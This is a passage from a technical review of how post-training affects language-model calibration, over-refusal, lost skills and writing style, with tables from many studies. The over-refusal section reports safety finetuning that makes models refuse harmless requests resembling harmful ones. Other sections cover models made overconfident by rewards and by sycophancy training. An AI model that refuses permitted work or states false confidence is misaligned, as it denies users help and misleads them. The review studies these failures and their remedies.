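Calibration got worse on every measure, and the chat template explains only a small part of this. The damage to option probabilities varied widely between models. With the chat template, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma. That Gemma model was right on 58% of questions, so an ECE of 0.42 means it was almost completely confident nearly all the time. (The paper describes an average over all four options, but values this large fit a calculation on the chosen option alone.)

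The bottom two rows seem to show that even base models state their confidence badly. But the test was harsh, because the models had to rate each of the four options in turn, and three were always wrong. A model that stated 85% for every option would have an ECE of 0.60. This may partly explain why the result differs from that of Tian and colleagues (2023), who found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities in finished models.

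### Which training stage does the damage?

Comparing a base model with the finished model can't separate the effects of preference finetuning from those of SFT. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT and then DPO. They measured each model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

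*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted high-confidence errors along the Tulu 3 pipeline for Llama 3.1 8B. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, these were 3.83% of the total, 13.7 times the base model's share and 1.37 times the share after DPO. Most of the increase had therefore happened by the end of DPO.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT can also worsen calibration considerably on tests that differ from the training data. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others, reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

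SFT can repair calibration on familiar tasks. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it on data covering the seven benchmarks it used for testing. The average ECE was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO on the same data.

### Why pretraining calibrates and rewards need not

Pretraining and SFT minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log π for the text that actually comes next. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this can calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers, even though training doesn't explicitly target confidence.

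Suppose the model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its top answer to 60% on all these questions would reduce the average loss by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence can reduce the loss. They then assume, plausibly but without a full proof, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

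The adjustment is easy only if the model can compute, before it writes the first token, how its probability divides among the possible answers. It usually can for a simple factual question, but it may not be able to for a mathematics problem whose answer depends on several steps of reasoning it hasn't yet written.

More than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters broadly support the theory. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly, but underconfident when they reasoned first on grade-school mathematics. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it. More agreement would have improved calibration here, so narrower output doesn't always lead to overconfidence.

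Reward maximisation doesn't have the same pull towards calibration. Consider many questions that look alike to the model, where option A is right in 60% of cases and option B in the other 40%. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, however, the average reward is

0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time, with full confidence and 60% accuracy. A KL penalty softens this. If the reference model is calibrated and β is 0.1, the odds of A at the optimum are 1.5 × e², or about 11:1, so the model is 92% confident and still right 60% of the time. No bias in the labels is necessary for this.

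### Preference collapse on answer options

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose preference collapse as a related cause. In preference collapse, the optimum of the training objective exaggerates one answer's advantage over another. This might carry over from the training pairs to the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions, so that the model would put nearly all its probability on one option even when it has little reason to.

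The paper doesn't test in isolation the link between collapse on preference pairs and overconfidence on options. A direct test would train the same model with several values of β and check whether the two rise together. The paper's four models also can't show how common the problem is, because it selected them for their poor calibration. It left out Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated.

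Their remedy, calibration-aware finetuning (CFT), is SFT on multiple-choice questions, with the loss applied only to the letter of the correct answer. They used 3,000 questions from three datasets and compared CFT with temperature scaling, which divides all option logits by a single constant chosen on separate data. The table shows accuracy, and ECE on new questions from the same datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT |
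|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

CFT cut the error by 65–88% without hurting accuracy, and the models did about as well as before in chat comparisons. Its advantage over temperature scaling is smaller than the Llama row suggests. On ARC, a science test outside the training data, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CFT for Vicuna and matched it for Llama. Temperature scaling also had a lower error on all four models when Xiao and colleagues checked the probability of every option, not just the top one. It leaves the order of the options unchanged, so much of the miscalibration must come from probabilities that are too extreme.

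CFT's success doesn't confirm that preference collapse caused the miscalibration. CFT trains the model with cross-entropy on questions in the test format, and by Nakkiran and colleagues' argument, that should improve calibration whatever the cause.

Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. They define a threshold, ACC*, as the highest accuracy that any setting of the network's weights can reach with zero ECE. They show that a suitably trained model with accuracy below ACC* (the calibratable regime) has an ECE between zero and 2 × (ACC* − accuracy). A model with accuracy above ACC* (the non-calibratable regime) can't have zero ECE. If ACC* is 60%, for example, a suitably trained model with 50% accuracy would have an ECE of at most 0.20, which could in principle be reduced to zero.

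A model that is right 83% of the time could keep that accuracy and have no confidence error by giving its chosen option a probability of 0.83 on every question. The threshold can therefore only come from limits of the network or its training.

A second method, regularised CFT, also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty on calibration error. It raised accuracy on the three datasets by 17 to 23 points over the original models, with an ECE between 0.047 and 0.099. On ARC it was no more accurate than plain CFT, so most of the gain seems specific to those datasets. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares these methods with a newer one, CALM, and reports that CALM performs best on unfamiliar data.

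### Reward models that favour confident wording

Preference labels could also reward confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with RewardBench, a set of prompts with chosen and rejected answers. They made two copies of each answer and added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even for rejected answers. A model trained with DPO showed the same pattern when they used its log-ratios as rewards.

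They propose two corrections to PPO. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores the rest as r, and uses

r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If an answer scores 1 above average, stating 90% confidence earns an extra 0.8, while stating 20% costs 0.6. If the answer scores 1 below average, the signs reverse.

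The table shows the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly. The third column shows the control for PPO-M. The control uses the original reward model but, as in PPO-M, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts ask the model to state its confidence.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
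| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

The control is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence. With identical prompts, the original reward model led to a higher ECE than the corrected one in every row.

It is less clear that this bias explains how ordinary RLHF affects calibration. Leng and colleagues write that plain PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B the calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy rose. When the model reasoned before answering GSM8K questions, accuracy increased from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, which is what would happen if it stated nearly full confidence both before and after training. Ordinary training prompts also rarely ask for a confidence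 score, so the bias would have to act through a confident tone, which the test with added scores doesn't measure.

Neither correction teaches the model to express degrees of confidence. The PPO-C bonus is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy is to state 100% whenever the answer will probably score above average and 0% otherwise. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C brought stated confidence closer to accuracy overall, cutting ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, but the stated confidence was hardly more useful for telling correct answers from mistakes (AUROC went from 0.582 to 0.584).

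### Confidence in the model's own answers

Stated confidence also depends on where the answer appears. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed finished models a question with an answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU, confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

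They call this ownership bias. It runs against what sycophancy would predict, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer.

On MMLU, the test placed all four options in the model's turn, one after another, so the "own" answers were not ones the model had chosen. A model normally writes answers it rates as likely, so an answer's presence in its turn is usually some evidence that the answer is right, but in this test it was not. The bias also appeared in open-ended versions, though it was mostly smaller. On MMLU questions without options, confidence rose by 8, 17 and 20 points. Authorship may not explain the whole gap, because one prompt used the words "your answer" and the other "the answer".

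A user can take advantage of the effect by copying the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be correct. This needs no training, and it reduced ECE on average for all three measures. But the experiments cover only finished models, so they can't show whether the bias comes from preference finetuning or from the earlier SFT on conversations.

### Guessing and verifiable rewards

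Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who select models by such scores will favour models that guess. If a wrong answer lost 3 points and a right one earned 1, answering would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence.

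The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain why their probabilities are miscalibrated. A model could guess and still correctly report that it has a 10% chance of being right.

Verifiable rewards usually give 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and measured calibration on five benchmarks. They reported ECE and an overconfidence error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

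| Model and measure | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO, token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Before GRPO, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Whether GRPO harmed calibration depends on the metric. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence as accuracy rose. Overconfidence error rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell for both, and after training stated confidence was almost useless for telling them apart.

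The overconfidence error is one part of the ECE in the published formula, so it can't be larger than the ECE, yet it is in the second row. Ma and colleagues may have averaged only over the overconfident bins. They also report that average confidence on a competition test rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. With the 42.5% accuracy they give for that test, this would imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but they report 0.37, so the confidence and ECE figures probably use different definitions of confidence.

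Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. When correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, making correct answers more likely raises average confidence, which is already too high. They treat accuracy as fixed when they calculate the calibration gradient, but accuracy also rises, which narrows the gap. If calibration error is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, accuracy always rises at least as much as average confidence, so the conflict disappears.

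The DCPO method works well in practice. The model writes its solution and then a confidence score, and each part receives a separate reward. The solution is rewarded for being correct, and the confidence score for being close to a mixture of the answer's own correctness and the share of correct answers in its group. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.128. RLCR, an earlier method that combines both goals in one reward, had a similar ECE of 0.139 but only 56.5% accuracy. Without this separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

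### A test of sycophantic rewards

Rewarding a model for agreeing with false claims might make its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy in general. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with planted wrong answers, then measured the probabilities it assigned to the answer options on 1,000 MMLU questions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after neutral SFT and 0.103 after the sycophantic training. The sycophantic training was expected to raise ECE, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against neutral SFT). Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. Sahoo suggests that the model was resistant to the training, since before training it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts.

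Even a clearer result would have been hard to attribute to sycophancy, because training rewarded confident wording as well. The test questions also contained no user opinion for the model to agree with. Questions where the user states a false belief would be more likely to reveal an effect on confidence.

### Less likely training answers, more confident models

DPO can make models more confident while making the chosen responses in its training data less likely. This is possible because confidence in an answer depends on the combined probability of all the texts that give it, and the chosen response is only one of them.

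Suppose a chosen text answers a question correctly and has a probability of 10%. Other texts with the right answer have a combined probability of 50%, and texts with a wrong answer have the remaining 40%. The table shows three ways training could cut the chosen text's probability to 1%.

| Where the probability goes | Chosen text | Other texts with the right answer | Texts with the wrong answer | Confidence |
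|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% | 40% | 60% in the right answer |
| Other wordings of the right answer | 1% | 59% | 40% | 60% in the right answer |
| One favourite wording of the right answer, which also draws from wrong answers | 1% | 94% | 5% | 95% in the right answer |
| The wrong answer | 1% | 9% | 90% | 90% in the wrong answer |

The chosen text loses the same amount each time, but confidence can stay the same, rise with good reason or rise in a mistake.

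The squeezing effect moves probability towards whatever is already most likely, so it would tend to make the leading answer more probable. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of chosen answers fell while top-token probabilities rose in the same DPO runs, but they didn't measure calibration. In the image-captioning experiment with the cooling weight, standard DPO produced more peaked predictions and about twice the calibration error. This is the closest to a direct test, though it concerns captions rather than answers to questions. *The Alignment Paradox* found that first-token probabilities became sharper at each stage as confident errors increased, but this correlation can't show that one caused the other.

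None of these studies tests whether the probability lost by chosen answers moves to the options in which a model becomes overconfident. Researchers could test whether squeezing causes the overconfidence by training one model with standard DPO and another with a weaker push against unlikely rejected answers, stopping both at the same accuracy, and comparing their ECE on multiple-choice questions. If it does, the second model should be better calibrated. If the main cause is that the reward does not depend on calibration, the two should be about equally overconfident.

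## Over-refusal, lost skills and changes of style

A finetuned model has to answer many kinds of prompts that its training data never covered. Even when every label is correct, training can make the model refuse harmless requests, lose skills, or write in a recognisable style that nobody asked for.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request that looks harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, from March 2026, reproduced the problem with a standard recipe, finetuning two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused many harmless ones that looked similar.

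The study explains this with the similarity kernel, which measures how strongly an update on one prompt changes the model's predictions for another. It compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes was large and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so refusals learned on one kind could keep spreading to the other.

The size of the kernel doesn't show whether refusals or helpful answers gain more. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked at the direction too. When a model takes a small training step on harmful prompts, the odds that it refuses a look-alike change by

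Δ log [π(refusal) / π(answer)] ≈ η × (⟨g_refuse, g_harmful⟩ − ⟨g_answer, g_harmful⟩)

Here g_harmful is the gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering the look-alike. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to those for refusing than to those for answering. If each step raises the log-probability of refusing by 0.05 and that of answering by 0.02, a hundred steps multiply the odds of refusing rather than answering by e³, or about 20. Gradient overlap can also make models refuse less, as happened with DPO on pairs of refusals.

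### Contrastive refinement

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes contrastive refinement, an extra training stage before the ordinary safety finetuning that teaches the model to refuse. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones from the XSTest benchmark that resemble harmful prompts. At a middle layer, the loss pulls the representations of prompts of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart, most strongly for the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay frozen during this stage.

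The table gives the share of look-alikes that each model answered, averaged over four benchmarks (CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest). The average leaves out XSTest because it overlaps with the training data. The last two columns give the share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

| Model | Answered: SFT | Answered: SFT with look-alikes added | Answered: refinement, then SFT | Safe: SFT | Safe: refinement, then SFT |
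|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 78% | 88% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 82% | 92% | 93% | 91% |

Refinement also made the kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes much smaller, as the explanation predicts. Adding XSTest prompts to the SFT data was far less effective, and the resulting models still refused 16–26% of the XSTest prompts. Some of refinement's advantage may come from more concentrated training, because it had a whole stage for the look-alikes, while this control mixed them with about 21,000 other examples.

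The method has some drawbacks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on a science test and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, another question-answering test. For each of the two larger models, a judge model rated the refined version's answers above the SFT version's in only 46% of comparisons.

### A graded test of similarity

If similarity causes over-refusal, refusals should become rarer as harmless prompts become less like the harmful ones in the training data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training prompts but keep the rest, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless prompt three times, moving further from the original each time.

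Before safety finetuning, a version of Llama-3-8B without built-in refusals refused only 2–4% of the prompts in any group. Afterwards, it refused 71% of the closest prompts, and 71%, 64% and 45% of the successive rewrites. This is the best evidence for the similarity explanation. The same test on Llama 2 is less clear. Its refusals already fell from 22% to 3% across the rewrites before safety finetuning, so some rewrites were evidently just less suspicious.

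Xue and colleagues then added 248 of these harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to the safety training data. They compared this with training on about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They also tried reinforcement learning (RL) with a rule-based reward. The table shows the results for the Llama-3-8B version.

| Outcome | Before training | SFT, Alpaca | SFT, matched prompts | RL, Alpaca | RL, matched prompts |
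|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 17% | 100% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
| Refused harmless prompts in JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Refused grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Answered harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% | 8% | 25% |

Matched prompts reduced over-refusal under both methods, but the models also answered harmful requests more often. The SFT baseline looks unusually bad because it refused nearly all mathematics problems. With a similar number of Alpaca examples, the SFT models in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* refused only 28–66% of OR-Bench prompts. The benefit of matched prompts may therefore be smaller with better-tuned training.

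The RL results suggest that over-refusal isn't peculiar to SFT, which taught the refusals in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Neither study tested DPO.

Similarity between harmless and harmful prompts is the best explanation for over-refusal, because the labels in these experiments were correct. The main rival explanation is that the training data lacks harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the model can't learn from the labels where to stop refusing. Adding such prompts should help under either explanation. In commercial models, raters who prefer caution in doubtful cases could also contribute. Researchers could measure this by asking raters to choose between a refusal and a good answer to prompts the raters already know are harmless.

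### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is a fall in benchmark scores after alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported it for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) found that average scores on few-shot tasks, where the prompt includes worked examples, fell after SFT. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), scores fell further as training raised the reward.

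More recent results are mixed. DPO raised Olmo 3's scores in both mathematics and factual recall, so preference training doesn't always weaken a model's skills. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found that the loss can also differ sharply between tasks within one model. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with an added SFT term. In most pairs, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened version without the figures and dates. The study repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested the resulting models on three tasks of 160 questions each.

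| Task | Required output | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Three fields from a filing | −0.55 points |
| Tool calls | A function name with its arguments | −3.52 points |
| Routing | One of five labels, with nothing else | −30 points |

Only the tool calls appeared in the preference data, so direct training on a task doesn't explain which skills survived. The study suggests that training on long answers did the most damage where the task required a very short one. During training, routing answers that broke the required format increased only temporarily, but wrong labels kept increasing, so the model lost more than the ability to follow the format. With only three tasks, the link between damage and answer length could easily be a coincidence. Extraction may also have benefited from familiar material, because at least half of its questions were about a company and section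 that were also in the preference data.

The scoring method can also make a model appear to lose a skill. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching but 98.8% when the scorer accepted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer. The model had changed how it wrote the section number but still found the right section.

### Averaging weights and mixing in pretraining data

Model averaging combines the weights before and after preference training:

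θ_average = (1 − w) × θ_before + w × θ_after

With w = 0.5, the result lies halfway between the two models. If the reward gained is proportional to the distance moved, and the skill lost is proportional to the square of that distance, the halfway model keeps half of the gain and loses a quarter as much skill as the fully finetuned model. Real networks may not behave this way, but *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found that averaging gave the best trade-off of the methods it compared. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

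Averaging can repair calibration too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version restored calibration while maintaining or improving accuracy.

Ouyang and colleagues instead mixed updates on pretraining text into RLHF. These updates directly reward the model for continuing to predict ordinary text. They greatly reduced the loss of skills and did not make raters like the answers any less, although some benchmark scores stayed below the original model's.

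These remedies fit the idea that skills are lost as the model drifts from its starting point. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites Pollanen (2026), who varied β in a Llama model and found that larger preference margins correlated with worse logical reasoning (−0.91). But the amount of drift can't explain which skills are lost, because in the company-filings experiment the same trained models lost 30 points on one task and almost nothing on another.

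One rival explanation is that different abilities compete for the same parts of the network. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that the neurons most important for safety and for helpfulness overlap, but that the two require different activation patterns. Averaging can't show which explanation is right, because it shrinks every part of the update, including whichever part caused the damage. A better test would be to train some models on long preferred answers and others on short ones, stop training at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and compare their scores on tasks that need short answers.

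### Changes in wording and formatting

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted 24 features of wording, punctuation and layout in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models. On average, "in conclusion" appeared about 50 times as often in the models' outputs as in a large sample of human text, and "delve into" about 37 times as often. Semicolons appeared only 3% as often. Mahapatra argues that ordinary quality scores miss such shifts. Using "in conclusion" in a single answer is not a fault, so the change is visible only when you count phrases across many answers.

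The prompts asked for essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change, but the human sample contains many kinds of documents, most of which have fewer conclusions than essays do. Human essays on the same subjects would be a better baseline.

Comparisons of formatting also depend on the choice of sample. One small OLMo model had a header rate about 2,100 times that of its human sample, which contained almost no headers in this format. Compared with the study's other sample, the ratio would be about 2.6.

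Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions to test whether post-training caused the changes. None of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.25), and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training isn't the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because the average amplification more than doubled in three of the four pairs and the test was too noisy to rule out a large effect. It also conflicts with the end of the abstract, where Mahapatra writes that preference optimisation reshapes language.

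In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings and compared only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. The post-trained models also shared fewer long word sequences with a corpus of human text than the base models did. This second measure doesn't depend on detectors, which may be especially good at recognising chatbot text because they were trained on so much of it.

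They then calculated the average difference between a finished model's internal activations and those of its base model, and removed that direction from the finished model's activations as it wrote. This lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 percentage points for eight of eleven models. It had little effect on Olmo 3 Instruct and a Tulu 3 model, so a single direction doesn't capture the style of every model.

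### Do raters' preferences cause the style?

Biased labels are a plausible cause of these changes in style. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that raters slightly prefer certain words and that training magnifies this preference. The magnification can be large. A 59% preference for answers containing a word corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and with β = 0.1 that gap multiplies the odds of such an answer by about 37 at the optimum. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) makes a similar argument about headers, lists and bold text, which raters may read as signs of a well-organised answer. The length bias in preference labels works the same way.

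Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. The model that used "delve into" most often in Mahapatra's study was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no preference training. *The Last Fingerprint* also suggests that raters' tastes increase the use of em dashes, but on average Mahapatra's models used them only 18% as often as the human sample did.

SFT on polished answers is the main rival explanation, and comparing base and finished models can't separate its effects from those of preference training. The choice of training data probably matters as well. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a "not X but Y" construction in Mandarin answers from 12 open checkpoints, including base, SFT and DPO versions. These checkpoints used it at most 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text and between 2.38 and 8.68 in commercial models. SFT and DPO therefore don't automatically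 produce this habit. Researchers could test label bias directly by training one model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs whose answers have the same formatting and equally common words.

Preference training seems to change style more than knowledge. In Olmo 3, DPO raised the chat score far more than the factual recall score, although points on the two tests aren't directly comparable. Anand and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which suitable prompts made base models reproduce much of the surface behaviour of finished models. The base models must therefore already have most of what they need for that behaviour. None of these studies measures changes in style and knowledge on a common scale, so it is still unknown how much more style changes.
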